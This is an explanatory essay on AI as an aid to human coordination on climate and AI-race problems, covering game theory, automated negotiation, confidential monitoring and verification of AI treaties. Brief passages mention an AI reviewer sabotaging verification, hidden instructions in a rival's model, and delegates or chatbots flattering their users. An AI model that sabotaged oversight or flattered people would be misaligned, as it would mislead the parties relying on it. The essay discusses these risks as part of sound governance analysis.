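# AI as an aid to coordination on global challenges, and the case for and against human-AI coupling

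## The problem of coordination and what human-AI coupling means

A coordination aid is a system that helps several parties reach, choose or keep to a joint course of action. Examples include traffic lights and treaty secretariats. In recent years researchers and public bodies have also tried using AI systems to summarise debates, draft compromises, bargain for clients or divide common resources. Some proposals go further and describe a lasting partnership for problems as large as climate change, in which people set the goals and make the final decisions while AI systems supply computation. Here, "human-AI coupling" refers to that arrangement, though the term is not standard in the literature.

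The proposals start from the old observation that people who are well informed and agree that a danger is real often still fail to act on it together. AI development in 2026 is an example. In July, 1,171 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that each company and each country is under pressure not to slow down alone. In September, the four biggest AI laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on a Saturday (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Days later, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), an Associated Press report, listed the obstacles: competition at home and abroad, the profit motive, and opposition from President Trump.

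### Why capable people fail to act together

Economists speak of a collective-action problem when each party's own incentives lead to a result that is worse for all. Groups can also fail to coordinate because members are uncertain what others will do, or because information is scattered among them. If twenty boats fish the same lake, an owner who takes an extra tonne earns the full price of it but bears perhaps a twentieth of the damage to the stock. Free-riding by overfishing is therefore profitable whatever the others do. On another lake, every owner would gladly hold back if the rest did, but they all keep fishing because none is sure the others will. On a third lake, the owners trust each other completely but still overfish, because each knows only their own catch and nobody knows how many fish are left.

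The remedies differ because free-riders need different rewards, wary owners need assurance, and owners with partial knowledge need a way to pool it. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) make a related distinction between coordination and cooperation in a chapter about workplaces, using the example of a road. Drivers must coordinate on which side to drive on, but they also need incentives to cooperate by not crossing over to overtake.

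### The collective-risk dilemma in numbers

The collective-risk dilemma is a game in which a group must jointly pay enough to reach a target or risk losing what its members kept. Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced it in 2008 as a simplified model of climate policy. Six players receive 40 euros each, and in each of ten rounds a player may pay 0, 2 or 4 euros into a common account. If the account reaches 120 euros, everyone keeps whatever they did not pay. If it falls short, there is a 90% chance that they all lose that money.

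If each player pays 20 euros, the account reaches exactly 120 and each keeps 20 for certain. If nobody pays, each has a one-in-ten chance of keeping 40 euros, which is worth 4 on average.

Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that no player can gain by changing only their own choice. If everyone pays 20 euros, a player who switches to paying nothing leaves the account at 100 euros, below the target, and the 40 euros they keep are then worth only 4. Paying more than 20 wastes money. If nobody else pays, a player can put in at most 40 euros, a third of the target, so the group still misses it and the player gains nothing by paying.

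How sure must a player be of the others? Take someone who must choose between paying 20 and paying nothing, and who thinks that each of the other five will independently pay 20 with probability *s*. Paying nothing is worth 4, since the other five cannot reach 120 without this player. Paying is worth 20 if all five pay and 2 if any of them does not. Paying is therefore better when

20*s*⁵ + 2(1 − *s*⁵) > 4,

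which means *s*⁵ > 1/9, or *s* above roughly 0.64. A sensible player who is 60 percent confident in each neighbour keeps the money, and one who is 70 percent confident pays. The target, the stakes and the risk are identical in the two cases. A coordination aid can help here without changing the payoffs at all, merely by giving people good reason to expect payment from one another. Even promises may do. Tavoni, Dannenberg and colleagues (2011), in *Inequality, communication, and the avoidance of disastrous climate change*, set the risk at one half, where paying nothing and paying the fair share are again both equilibria, and found that non-binding pledges raised the rate of success.

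In a prisoner's dilemma, assuring players that others will cooperate gives them no incentive to do the same. Steel, Mintz-Woo and DesRoches (2023), in *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change*, describe a version in which ten players can each put one dollar into a pot. The organiser multiplies the pot by five and divides it equally. If everyone gives, each player gains 4 dollars. But each dollar returns only 50 cents to its giver, so a player loses 50 cents by giving, whatever the others do. Even a player who knows that the other nine will give does better by keeping the dollar. Only a change in the incentives, such as a fine, a binding contract or the prospect of further rounds, will help.

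Further rounds help only if somebody notices the cheating. Dasdan (2026), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a working paper, gives an exact condition for the simplest arrangement, in which everyone cooperates until an alarm sounds and never again afterwards. Cooperation holds if

(1 − δ)*G* ≤ δψ*v*,

where *G* is the gain from cheating once, *v* is what each player gains when all cooperate rather than none, δ is the weight of the next round relative to the present one, and ψ is the chance that the alarm catches a cheat. In the ten-player pot *G* is 0.50 and *v* is 4. If the next round counts half as much as this one, ψ need be no more than one in eight. A fairly poor monitor would do, then, provided that it never raised a false alarm and that the players really would carry out so harsh a threat. So in a prisoner's dilemma, too, a computer has something to offer, but the useful service is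 checking who kept the bargain.

The two kinds of game can also turn into each other. As Steel and colleagues note, a coordination game reverts to a prisoner's dilemma when nobody knows where the threshold lies. Suppose the target in the six-player game is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 240 euros, so its average is still 120, and players can pay any sum they like. An extra euro now raises the chance of meeting the target by only 1 in 240, whereas with a known target the last euro needed decided the outcome. In the only equilibrium, each player pays just under 2 euros and expects to end with about 5.40. If all paid about 18, each could expect to end with 11. According to the literature surveyed in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, laboratory groups coordinate well on a known threshold and badly on an uncertain one, though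 they still do better than groups with no threshold. Pooling scattered information about the threshold could thus weaken the temptation to free-ride, even without fines or contracts.

### Ecological collapse and the race to build advanced AI

Ecological collapse shares the main features of the dilemma. Each party bears its own costs of prevention, everyone shares the loss, and there may be a threshold beyond which the loss occurs. *AI for a Planet Under Pressure* (Galaz, Schewenius et al., 2025) reports that humanity has already crossed several planetary boundaries, the estimated limits of a safe operating space for the Earth system. Because these limits are estimates, parties are more tempted to free-ride than in the laboratory game.

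The costs of prevention fall as more people take part. In 2000 Germany began to pay above-market prices for renewable electricity. Manufacturers expanded, the process spread abroad, and by the mid-2010s solar power could be cheaper than coal and gas in many parts of the world. Steel and colleagues model this by changing their ten-player pot so that people give in turn and each gift earns every later giver a 25-cent rebate. The first giver still loses 50 cents and the third breaks even. From the fourth onwards giving is profitable, so those players no longer need persuading.

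Theorists disagree about which game describes an AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) presents the race to superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, as a trust dilemma between states, in which both would rather hold back together, but if one races, the other does better to race too. It therefore has two equilibria, like the six-player game. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues argue that the game depends on how much the two states fear losing control of such a system. In their model, racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe. If the states fear catastrophe enough, both pause. If they fear it little and are evenly matched, racing is the only stable outcome. Between these extremes, the game is either a trust dilemma or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses and the laggard takes the chance to race.

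Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar division for two profit-seeking firms. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of that research, both firms face a risk of disaster that would end their profits. At low risk only racing is an equilibrium, at high risk only pacing is, and at intermediate risk both are. The model implies that two firms starting level would jointly gain by pacing when the hazard of disaster exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). Here *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of top development speed, α is the rate at which a firm's progress raises its own profit, and β is the rate at which it lowers the rival's. With *g* at one half and α − β at 4 percent a year, a hazard above 2 percent a year is enough. However, a firm acting alone ignores the harm to its rival, so racing can remain an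 equilibrium above that level. Assurance alone would be enough only at intermediate risk, and nobody has measured which range the real industry is in.

Climate change and the AI race also differ in ways that matter for designing a coordination aid. Nearly two hundred states and countless firms emit greenhouse gases, whereas so few actors have the computing power and talent to compete in AI that Roussel and colleagues can model the race with two players. Deep cuts in emissions would slow warming discernibly within about two decades. *Pacing the Frontier* warns of a faster process, the acceleration that may follow once AI systems automate AI research. Instruments around the world measure greenhouse gases in the air, but a firm can keep a new model secret for a time. Fudenberg and Koh find that this lag makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that cheats can build up a lead before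 its rival responds. Greenhouse gas concentrations would decline if emissions ceased, although a society that had collapsed would find it hard to recover. Roussel and colleagues treat loss of control over superintelligence as irreversible. Coordination is easier in the laboratory game than in either case, because the game has six players, a fixed deadline and payments that everyone can see.

### What people keep and what the machine does

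Human-AI coupling depends on separating computation from normative authority, which is the right to decide which goals count and to make decisions that bind others. An unequal version of the dilemma from Tavoni and colleagues illustrates this division. Three rich players have 40 euros left each, three poor players have 28 each, and the group still needs 84. If the group misses its target, everyone loses their savings with a probability of one half, so if nobody contributes more, a rich player keeps 20 euros on average and a poor player keeps 14.

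| Rule for sharing the 84 euros | Rich player pays / keeps | Poor player pays / keeps | Gain over inaction, rich / poor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal payments | 14 / 26 | 14 / 14 | 6 / 0 |
| Equal gains | 17 / 23 | 11 / 17 | 3 / 3 |
| Equal remainders | 20 / 20 | 8 / 20 | 0 / 6 |

A computer can instantly list these splits and all those in between, but the arithmetic doesn't determine which one to choose. Under coupling, the players choose the rule, or can at least reject it. In practice, they don't make the whole choice, because whoever programs a system to search for "the fair split" has already made part of it.

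Other papers use related terms. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) applies "human-AI coupled" to individual users and their tools. In *AI-enhanced collective intelligence*, Cui and Yasseri (2024) describe hybrid groups in which humans and AI make up for each other's weaknesses. They argue that AI cannot be an ethical decision-maker because it lacks intentionality, care and responsibility. They also argued that it could not interpret the nuances of human language, a claim that has not held up well. The case for human authority is stronger when it does not depend on what machines do badly, because forecasting fish stocks better than any biologist would not give a program the right to tell a village what to give up.

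The idea of human-AI coupling is older than the technology. In "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960), the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider proposed that people should set the goals, frame the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work in between. He had tracked his own working hours and found that about 85 percent of his "thinking" time went on preparing to think, by looking things up, calculating and plotting graphs. He saw the partnership as an interim stage, because he thought machines might eventually outdo the brain at most of its tasks. In his 1962 report *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Douglas Engelbart treated a person's language, tools, methods and training as one system to be improved as a whole, and imagined teams working together through linked computers. Both men wrote mainly about experts at their desks, but a decade later Chile's Project Cybersyn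 tried something comparable for a national economy.

### Four roles, from least to most delegation

An AI facilitator manages a discussion without proposing a decision. For example, the automated moderator of Stanford's Online Deliberation Platform runs the queue of speakers and prompts people who have said little. An AI mediator also drafts proposals or statements intended to be acceptable to people who disagree. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements from participants' written opinions, then revises them based on participants' criticisms. In both cases, the participants still decide what to accept or reject.

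An AI delegate speaks, negotiates or acts on behalf of a particular person or body. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) had players of the six-person game choose one of five simple programs to play for them. One program never contributed, and another contributed only if the other five players had together put in at least 10 units in the previous round. The players made this single choice before the game began and then watched. Such a delegate has one advantage over its owner if the other players can inspect its program, because wary players can then know what it will do.

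A social planner allocates a shared resource among the members of a group. In one experiment, a Google DeepMind system divided a common pool among players, who then decided how much to put back. A planner can respond to free-riding directly by giving less to those who return less. Because it decides who gets what, it counts as human-AI coupling only if the members choose the rule it follows and can overturn its allocations.

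## Arguments that AI can help people coordinate

The argument for human-AI coupling has four premises. First, people miss agreements that would benefit all of them because they lack enough attention, trust, and capacity to share what they know. Second, AI systems can ease these shortages. Third, people can accept this help and still decide which goals to pursue. Fourth, some dangers are too urgent to leave to slower ways of reforming institutions.

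### The premises one by one

A negotiation among 200 parties involves 19,900 pairs, and a mediator who gave each pair one hour would need about ten working years. Twenty yes-or-no issues combine into more than a million possible packages. Diplomats cope by forming blocs and leaving most packages unexamined. According to *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, negotiators often miss the best deal available to them, especially when time is short, there are many parties or they cannot speak openly. Distrust can also block a deal that everyone likes if nobody can check that the others would keep it. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *AI-Facilitated Human Cooperation*, a summary of a 2025 retreat, lists similar obstacles but adds mismatched incentives, which more capacity to negotiate does not remove.

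Unlike a human go-between, an AI system can hold thousands of conversations at once and be erased after processing a secret. Forethought proposes automated negotiation, treaty verification, and "structured transparency", meaning monitoring that reveals only the information needed to answer a specific question. It also argues that forecasting tools help people coordinate, because rivals who trust the same forecaster will expect the same future.

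The premise about ends also appears in *Amplifying Human Creativity and Problem Solving with AI Through Generative Collective Intelligence* (Kehler, Page and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people must specify and agree on the goals, since an AI system cannot find an answer unless it is given the question. In the method it proposes, people compare options two at a time and a computer turns the comparisons into scores. In the paper's example, ten people judge three handles for a spatula. Seven prefer A to B, six prefer A to C and eight prefer B to C. The computer gives each handle a value, treating the chance that it is chosen over another as its share of the two values combined. The values that best fit the choices are roughly 0.47 for A, 0.35 for B and 0.17 for C. These scores show how strong the preferences are as well as their order. As with the rules for sharing the 84 euros, people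 still have to decide whether to be bound by the result. Kehler is chief scientist of CrowdSmart.ai, a company that works on such systems.

The case for urgency depends on the order in which technologies arrive. Forethought expects the market to build most of these tools eventually, so a deliberate effort might bring one forward by months or perhaps years. During rapid AI progress, even that could be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it guards against. A group can also speed up a useful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one usually requires rivals to agree. Forethought suggests that around 30 percent of people working on existential risk should focus on such applications now. That figure is a judgement, as the essay does not estimate how much sooner a given effort would deliver a tool. The case for urgency also holds only if AI progresses at an intermediate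 speed. If progress is slow, ordinary reform may be enough, and if it is extremely fast, governments will not adopt the tools in time.

### Automated negotiation

Forethought's 2026 *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* described how automated negotiation might work. In this sketch, each party first briefs an AI delegate, which reads the relevant documents, asks about any preferences it is unsure of, and then chooses a bargaining strategy. The delegates communicate through a neutral mediator, which is a separate system run by a trusted third party or, when the stakes are higher, one with public code and cryptographic protection. The mediator receives confidential information from every party, searches for deals they would all like, and proposes these to the delegates. If something important and unexpected comes up, a delegate goes back to its party with questions. Otherwise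 it returns with a proposal and explains the downsides of holding out for more.

Suppose two states are bargaining over an emissions timetable and a fishing quota. The first values getting its way on the timetable at 7 points and on the quota at 3, and the second has the opposite priorities. If they split both issues evenly, each scores 5. If each gets its way on the issue it cares about more, each scores 7. They may never find this trade by talking, because if a state admits how much it wants the timetable, the other may demand more in return. If both states told a mediator their priorities in confidence, the mediator would find the trade immediately.

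People can still bluff a mediator that keeps their answers confidential. Suppose a rich state would pay up to 60 million dollars to keep a forest standing, the owner would accept 40 million, and the mediator always proposes the midpoint of the two figures it receives. If both are honest, they settle on 50 million. If only the owner bluffs, claiming to need 55 million, the owner gets 57.5 million. But if the state also bluffs, claiming a limit of 45 million, the mediator finds no deal, and the two lose a bargain worth a combined 20 million. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when buyer and seller keep their valuations private and a worthwhile deal may or may not exist, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without outside money. This limit applies to AI and human mediators alike. Forethought accepts that lying to the mediator will sometimes benefit a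 party, and hopes for designs in which lying rarely helps or the parties can't easily tell when it would.

The sketches also describe two technical obstacles. Nobody can yet provide the security that high-stakes talks would need, or make a delegate reliably serve its owner's deeper interests. A delegate trained on its owner's approval may bring back whatever deal the owner likes at first sight. Forethought therefore suggests starting with low-stakes matters such as office temperature. Delegation also poses a problem for the premise that people keep the choice of ends. An owner can reject the proposal they see, but the delegates and the mediator have chosen it from a million possible packages.

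### Confidential monitoring

The same sketches propose an AI auditor for agreements that would require one party to reveal its secrets. Suppose company A wants to prove to company B that it is keeping a bargain. They jointly hire the auditor and agree on the questions it will answer. The auditor goes through A's data, asks for anything that seems missing, and tests rival explanations of what it finds. It then reports its answers to both companies, along with how complete its access was and whether anyone seemed to be trying to mislead it. After both companies receive the report, the operator deletes A's data from the auditor's servers.

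The weak point is that B must believe the auditor saw the real records. A could fake the files, perhaps with the help of AI, and Forethought suggests starting with a prototype that tries to tell a genuine environment from a counterfeit one. B must also believe that the auditor ran the agreed program, and A must believe that no copy of its data escaped. More ambitious versions would use hardware to prove these things. Forethought lists its six technologies roughly from most to least achievable, starting with quick facilitation of group decisions and ending with confidential monitoring, the one an agreement on AI would need most. Earlier uses might include checking that a company has withheld only legally privileged documents from a court, or that a supplier's goods are ethically sourced.

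### How good an inspector must be

Suppose two states agree to hold back in AI development, with illustrative payoffs, not estimates. Each state gets 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that cheats undetected gets 4. If the other state detects the cheating in time, it starts racing too, and the cheater gets 1. Cheating therefore has a lower expected payoff than holding back if the chance of timely detection is greater than one in three.

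If *p* is the chance of detection, a cheat can expect

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 4 = 4 − 3*p*.

Holding back is worth 3, so restraint holds when 4 − 3*p* is at most 3, that is, when *p* is at least one third. A fairly poor monitor is therefore enough to sustain restraint, as in the ten-player pot.

The result depends on its assumptions, though. If cheating yields *T* when unseen and *c* when caught, restraint holds when the chance of being caught, *p*, is at least (*T* − 3)/(*T* − *c*). False alarms also reduce the value of being honest, because they end agreements that both sides were keeping.

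| Assumption | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|
| Original payoffs | 33% |
| One chance in ten that a false alarm starts a race between honest states | 40% |
| Late detection, so that a caught cheat still gets 2 | 50% |
| Cheating unseen pays 10 instead of 4 | 78% |

The final row is the most worrying for agreements about superintelligence, because a state that expects a permanent advantage from building it first is much harder to deter than one that expects an advantage for only a few years.

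Mutual racing also remains an equilibrium. Suppose a state gets 0 if it holds back while its rival races undetected. If the chance of detection is 50 percent, a state does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. If the chance of detection is 80 percent, a one-in-eight chance that the rival will hold back is enough. If it is exactly one third, the state would have to be certain that its rival will hold back. Better inspection therefore gives wary states some of the assurance they lack, as well as deterring cheating.

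### AI inspectors and who would trust them

People can physically inspect data centres today, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that this takes a lot of labour and cannot be continuous. An AI inspector could read code and experiment logs around the clock. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) includes such a reviewer among 28 ways to check compliance with a ban on certain AI research. It would screen all of a laboratory's code and report only findings relevant to the ban, such as that a file contains a new training algorithm, without revealing the details to human inspectors. Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has drafted an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence.

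Scher sees two problems with an AI reviewer. First, outside inspectors need to know that the right review happens every time, and that the reviewer is competent, cannot be tricked, and is not trying to sabotage the verification. Second, the two sides would have to agree on whose model to use. China would have reason to suspect hidden instructions in an American model, and the United States would have reason to suspect them in a Chinese one. Publishing the code would not necessarily remove these suspicions, because, as Galaz and colleagues observe, people do not automatically trust a model more when it is more transparent.

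Arms control has solved a similar verification problem before. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the treaty on intermediate-range nuclear missiles. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside but differed in its warheads. Inspectors told the two apart with radiation detectors, which both sides could understand and test. AI has no equivalent yet, because researchers who study the internal workings of neural networks cannot produce evidence about a model's likely behaviour that experts everywhere would accept.

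Engineers are working on parts of the trust problem. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre's computing clusters and the outside world to help establish what went in and out, without relying on a processor that both sides trust. The paper does not address whether the declared work obeys the rules, which an AI reviewer would check.

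The most thorough overview is Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews. It describes six layers of verification for projects that use thousands of AI chips for months:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure such things as power use
- whistleblower programmes
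- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The layers that depend on people are closest to ready, though their effectiveness is uncertain. States could probably get around the hardware layers until engineers make substantial progress.

Several weak layers can add up. In the illustrative game, six independent layers that each caught a cheat only 7 percent of the time would together catch 35 percent, just above the one third that restraint requires. False alarms add up in the same way. At 2 percent per layer, they would reach 11 percent, enough to raise the required detection rate above 35 percent. It is also doubtful that the layers would be independent, since a government that silences whistleblowers can also coach interviewees. If states used the same AI model to analyse the data from every layer, one successful trick could defeat several layers at once.

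Small experiments are even harder to find. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight high-end AI chips for about half of the new algorithms behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. No known method could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small tests fail at a larger scale, so a secret project would eventually have to run bigger experiments, which are easier to detect.

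*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests using export controls to test verification methods that later treaties might need. One method measures how long a chip takes to respond to a trusted server. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that responds within two milliseconds must be within 300 kilometres of the server. The method could show that a chip is somewhere it should not be, but it could not show what the chip is computing, and somebody would still have to act on the finding.

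Governments have so far agreed on less than any of these proposals assume. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the two countries would begin a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November. In late November, news emerged of an understanding that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but neither government explained how it would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). That same week, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Chinese and Western researchers, argued that verification could widen the range of risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

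### Proposals for ecological problems

In the chapter on collective decisions in *AI for a Planet Under Pressure*, Galaz and colleagues name several obstacles to cooperation on environmental problems. Large groups make it hard to punish free-riders or return favours, members differ in wealth and in what they want, and ecosystems respond with delays and sudden shifts. They add that researchers have neglected the temporary phases a group passes through on its way to cooperation, even though a transition to sustainability consists largely of such phases.

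Most of the suggested uses of AI are aids to understanding. Language models could help international bodies keep up with the scientific literature and compare national climate pledges. In another approach, simulated countries or taxpayers learn to serve their own interests under a set of rules, such as a negotiating procedure or a tax schedule. A second program learns to adjust the rules so that this selfish behaviour gives better results for the group. There are also planning tools for the people affected, such as a Utrecht University project that lets Dutch farmers, city planners and shipping interests evaluate AI-generated flood-protection strategies and see how each one would affect the other groups.

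The report acknowledges that climate policy involves value judgements and questions of who pays, which lead to gridlock even when the information is good. When contributors rated eight areas of sustainability research, collective decisions scored lowest for both data quality and AI model performance. Only 15 to 23 people rated each area, and their scores varied widely. Still, Google DeepMind paid for much of the project and some of its staff took part, so one might have expected the ratings to lean optimistic.

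*Position* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2026), a paper that calls for "planet-centered" AI, explains why a powerful optimiser may be the wrong tool. Turning a wind farm's turbines to catch the most wind is a "tame" problem, with one goal and a clear measure of success. Conservation is a "wicked" problem, because people disagree about the goal and because monitoring wildlife changes how people use the land. For wicked problems, Pérez-Ortiz wants AI to explore possible futures and support deliberation, and advises against automated decisions. This gives a practical reason for the premise that people should choose the ends, since a wicked problem has no agreed goal to give a machine.

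One of the paper's warnings concerns self-driving cars, which cut a vehicle's operating emissions by about 21 percent on average. But easier travel encourages people to travel more. Estimates of the increase in a household's mileage run from 2 to 47 percent, and an increase of 27 percent would cancel the saving. When manufacture and infrastructure are also counted, self-driving electric cars may emit around 8 percent more than ordinary electric ones. An efficiency tool doesn't stop people from driving more, so a group that wanted lower total emissions would still have to agree on a limit, which is what a coordination aid would help them do.

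Pérez-Ortiz claims that in wicked domains, AI systems optimised for narrow goals are more likely to worsen instability than to reduce it. Evidence could refute this claim, but a test would require an agreed measure of instability across a whole social and ecological system, and Pérez-Ortiz concedes that any metric will oversimplify. For now, the claim is a reason to monitor such AI systems after deployment and to be ready to withdraw them.

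### Evidence that the capacity exists

The best evidence on whether AI can supply the missing knowledge comes from forecasting. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that a team of ten professional forecasters from the platform Metaculus beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question. If the teams were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 94 percent of the time. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had led by 20 points. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute announced in July that AI agents were statistically level with skilled human forecasters on its own benchmark. De Neufville had doubted a year before that language models could compete, and now works with an AI forecasting company.

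Four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Pooling more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 trailed the professionals by 12 points.

Forecasts of this quality could ease one obstacle to agreement, since groups coordinate better when they know where a dangerous threshold lies. However, contest questions resolve within months, so forecasters can learn from their mistakes and everyone can see who was right. A threshold in the climate system may be decades away, and the world will cross it only once. Also, nobody in a forecasting contest forges the evidence, as a state hiding a data centre would. The results are strong evidence that AI can reason about the future as well as experts can, but much weaker evidence that it can inspect an unwilling party or that rivals would believe its findings.

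### Institutions and interests as the bottleneck

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, AI may find new drugs sooner, but clinical trials will still take years. Two of the three made a longer case in 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transformed society without acting as independent agents. Applied to coordination, their position suggests that faster negotiation will not remove the reasons treaties fail, such as governments protecting their industries, ministries competing, and legislatures refusing to ratify.

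Arms control offers some support for the view that states lack willingness more than technology. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives its members the right to demand a short-notice inspection of any facility in any member state, and the host may not refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. A lack of technology cannot explain this, because the inspectors and their equipment were available. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) points the same way, although it presents its conclusion as encouragement. It finds that many ideal verification tools do not exist, but that states can often make up for this by granting physical access to data centres. This suggests that willing states can often manage without the new tools.

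One reply is that states' willingness depends partly on what they can verify. In the illustrative game, a better chance of detection made restraint the sensible choice even though the payoffs for restraint, cheating and racing did not change. Baker and colleagues point to American and Chinese lawmakers who appeared to retreat from strict AI rules for fear of falling behind the other country. Verification would reduce that fear. A discreet inspector might also make it politically easier to request an inspection, because the request would no longer expose the host's industrial secrets. This is a guess, though, and the unused right in the chemical weapons treaty shows how politically difficult such requests can be.

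Another reply comes from Kapoor and colleagues themselves, who start from a bottleneck and then ask whether institutions can change so that it no longer limits progress. In medicine, that means asking whether computer simulation or a reformed regulator could shorten trials. In diplomacy, one could ask which delays come from translating, comparing texts and consulting ministries, tasks AI might help with, and which come from disagreement over who should pay.

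These replies work only for parties that would prefer mutual restraint if they could count on it. Suppose one state is so confident of winning that it values the race at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3. It will race even if an inspector catches every violation, unless others reward it for restraint or threaten to punish it for racing. A country whose income depends on oil may fully understand a climate proposal and still reject it. AI could help find compensation that such parties would accept, but someone would have to be willing to provide it.

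### The comparison with the internet

Another objection is based on the history of the internet, which gave people cheap communication across borders and access to most published knowledge. It seemed more promising for coordination than language models do. It did help people organise, and many early online communities ran well on reputation and informal rules. Later, companies learned to design their platforms to hold users' attention. Pérez-Ortiz cites an audit of Twitter, now X, in which the ranking algorithm amplified emotional posts and hostility towards opposing groups, even though users did not prefer the political posts it selected. AI companies also compete for users, and a chatbot that flatters people could make them less willing to compromise.

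Pérez-Ortiz also draws on research by Kentaro Toyama, who found that technology amplifies existing conditions, speeding progress where things are going well and widening gaps where they are not. One supporting fact is that poverty in the United States did not fall over four decades of digital innovation. This is weak evidence, because much else changed in those decades and the official poverty rate leaves out tax credits and food assistance. Still, the general pattern is a reason to doubt that AI will create a will to cooperate where none exists.

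Defenders of coordination tools argue that only a few companies control the most capable AI systems, so there are fewer people to persuade than there were on the early internet. Some of those companies' leaders also fear that their own products will cause a catastrophe, which was not true of the founders of social networks. And for some purposes, such as a treaty between two governments, only a small number of officials would need to use the tools, so success would not depend on the habits of billions of people. But the concentration of control has a drawback, because the companies best placed to build a neutral mediator are also competing in the race that the mediator would have to restrain.

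Forethought argues that somebody will build these tools anyway, and that early work can influence which versions appear and who gets them. It grants that coordination technology could also help companies collude or people plan a coup, and says it is not yet confident which versions are safest to promote. It expects firms to pay for negotiation and facilitation tools, but calls for government and charitable funding for confidential monitoring, which may need large investments whose benefits go mostly to the public. Without that funding, tools that help a company get better terms from its suppliers could reach the market long before tools that help states check compliance with a treaty.

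Even with funding, trust takes time to build. The Cooperative AI Foundation recommends moving from low-stakes uses to high-stakes ones as the tools mature and gain legitimacy, with pilots in places such as California, Taiwan and Estonia. This is sensible advice for any system that people must rely on, but it is hard to reconcile with the premise that some dangers are urgent. A treaty auditor that must first build its reputation in small disputes may not yet be trusted when the first serious agreement on AI needs one.

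## Arguments about control and accountability

Even if a coordination aid works well and people trust it, it could undermine the premise that people choose the goals, because they might keep formal authority over those goals while losing control of them in practice. When a decision made jointly by people and AI causes harm, there may also be nobody who can fairly be held accountable.

In a hypothetical coastal country, an AI system at the fisheries ministry analyses survey data, catch records and sea temperatures every autumn and proposes a cod quota for the coming year. The minister reads a two-page summary and signs. By law the decision is the minister's alone, so the arrangement counts as human-AI coupling.

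### Framing the options

Like the owner of an AI delegate, the minister sees only the options the system passes on, and will not notice if it has left out a plan.

The order of the options can matter as much as which options are included, even when everybody votes freely and nobody lies. Suppose the ministry lets three groups vote on three plans, which they rank as follows.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
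|---|---|---|---|
| Inshore boats | Close the spawning grounds | Shorten the season | Cut every boat's quota |
| Trawler companies | Shorten the season | Cut every boat's quota | Close the spawning grounds |
| Harbour towns | Cut every boat's quota | Close the spawning grounds | Shorten the season |

Two of three groups prefer closing the grounds to shortening the season, two prefer shortening the season to cutting quotas, and two prefer cutting quotas to closing the grounds. If an AI mediator first holds a vote between closure and the shorter season, closure wins but then loses to the quota cut. Closure wins overall if the first vote is between the shorter season and the quota cut, and the shorter season wins overall if the first vote is between closure and the quota cut. The order the mediator chooses therefore decides the result, even though the groups cast every vote. The Marquis de Condorcet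 described cyclical majorities like these in 1785.

Technical settings can also contain a choice of ends. Suppose a quota of 50,000 tonnes carries a 5 percent risk that the stock will collapse, and 60,000 tonnes carries a 10 percent risk. A system that searches for the largest catch with a risk of at most 5 percent will propose 50,000. The programmer who set that limit has decided a political question, whether 10,000 more tonnes are worth the extra risk. Over time, the ministry may also change its aims to suit the tool. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* cites the political theorist Langdon Winner's term for adjusting ends to the available means, "reverse adaptation". Officials with good estimates of tonnes and revenue might stop asking whether young people can still afford to enter the trade.

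The best defence of coupling is that somebody always frames the options. A civil servant who drafts three plans for a minister has the same power as the filter and leaves less evidence of how they used it. A ministry could publish the system's settings, let anyone rerun the search with a 10 percent limit, and let each group add a plan to the list. It could also use a second system to find the best plans the first one left out. No agenda in the vote above is neutral, but a computer can at least reveal the cycle, so the groups can bargain over it openly or draw lots.

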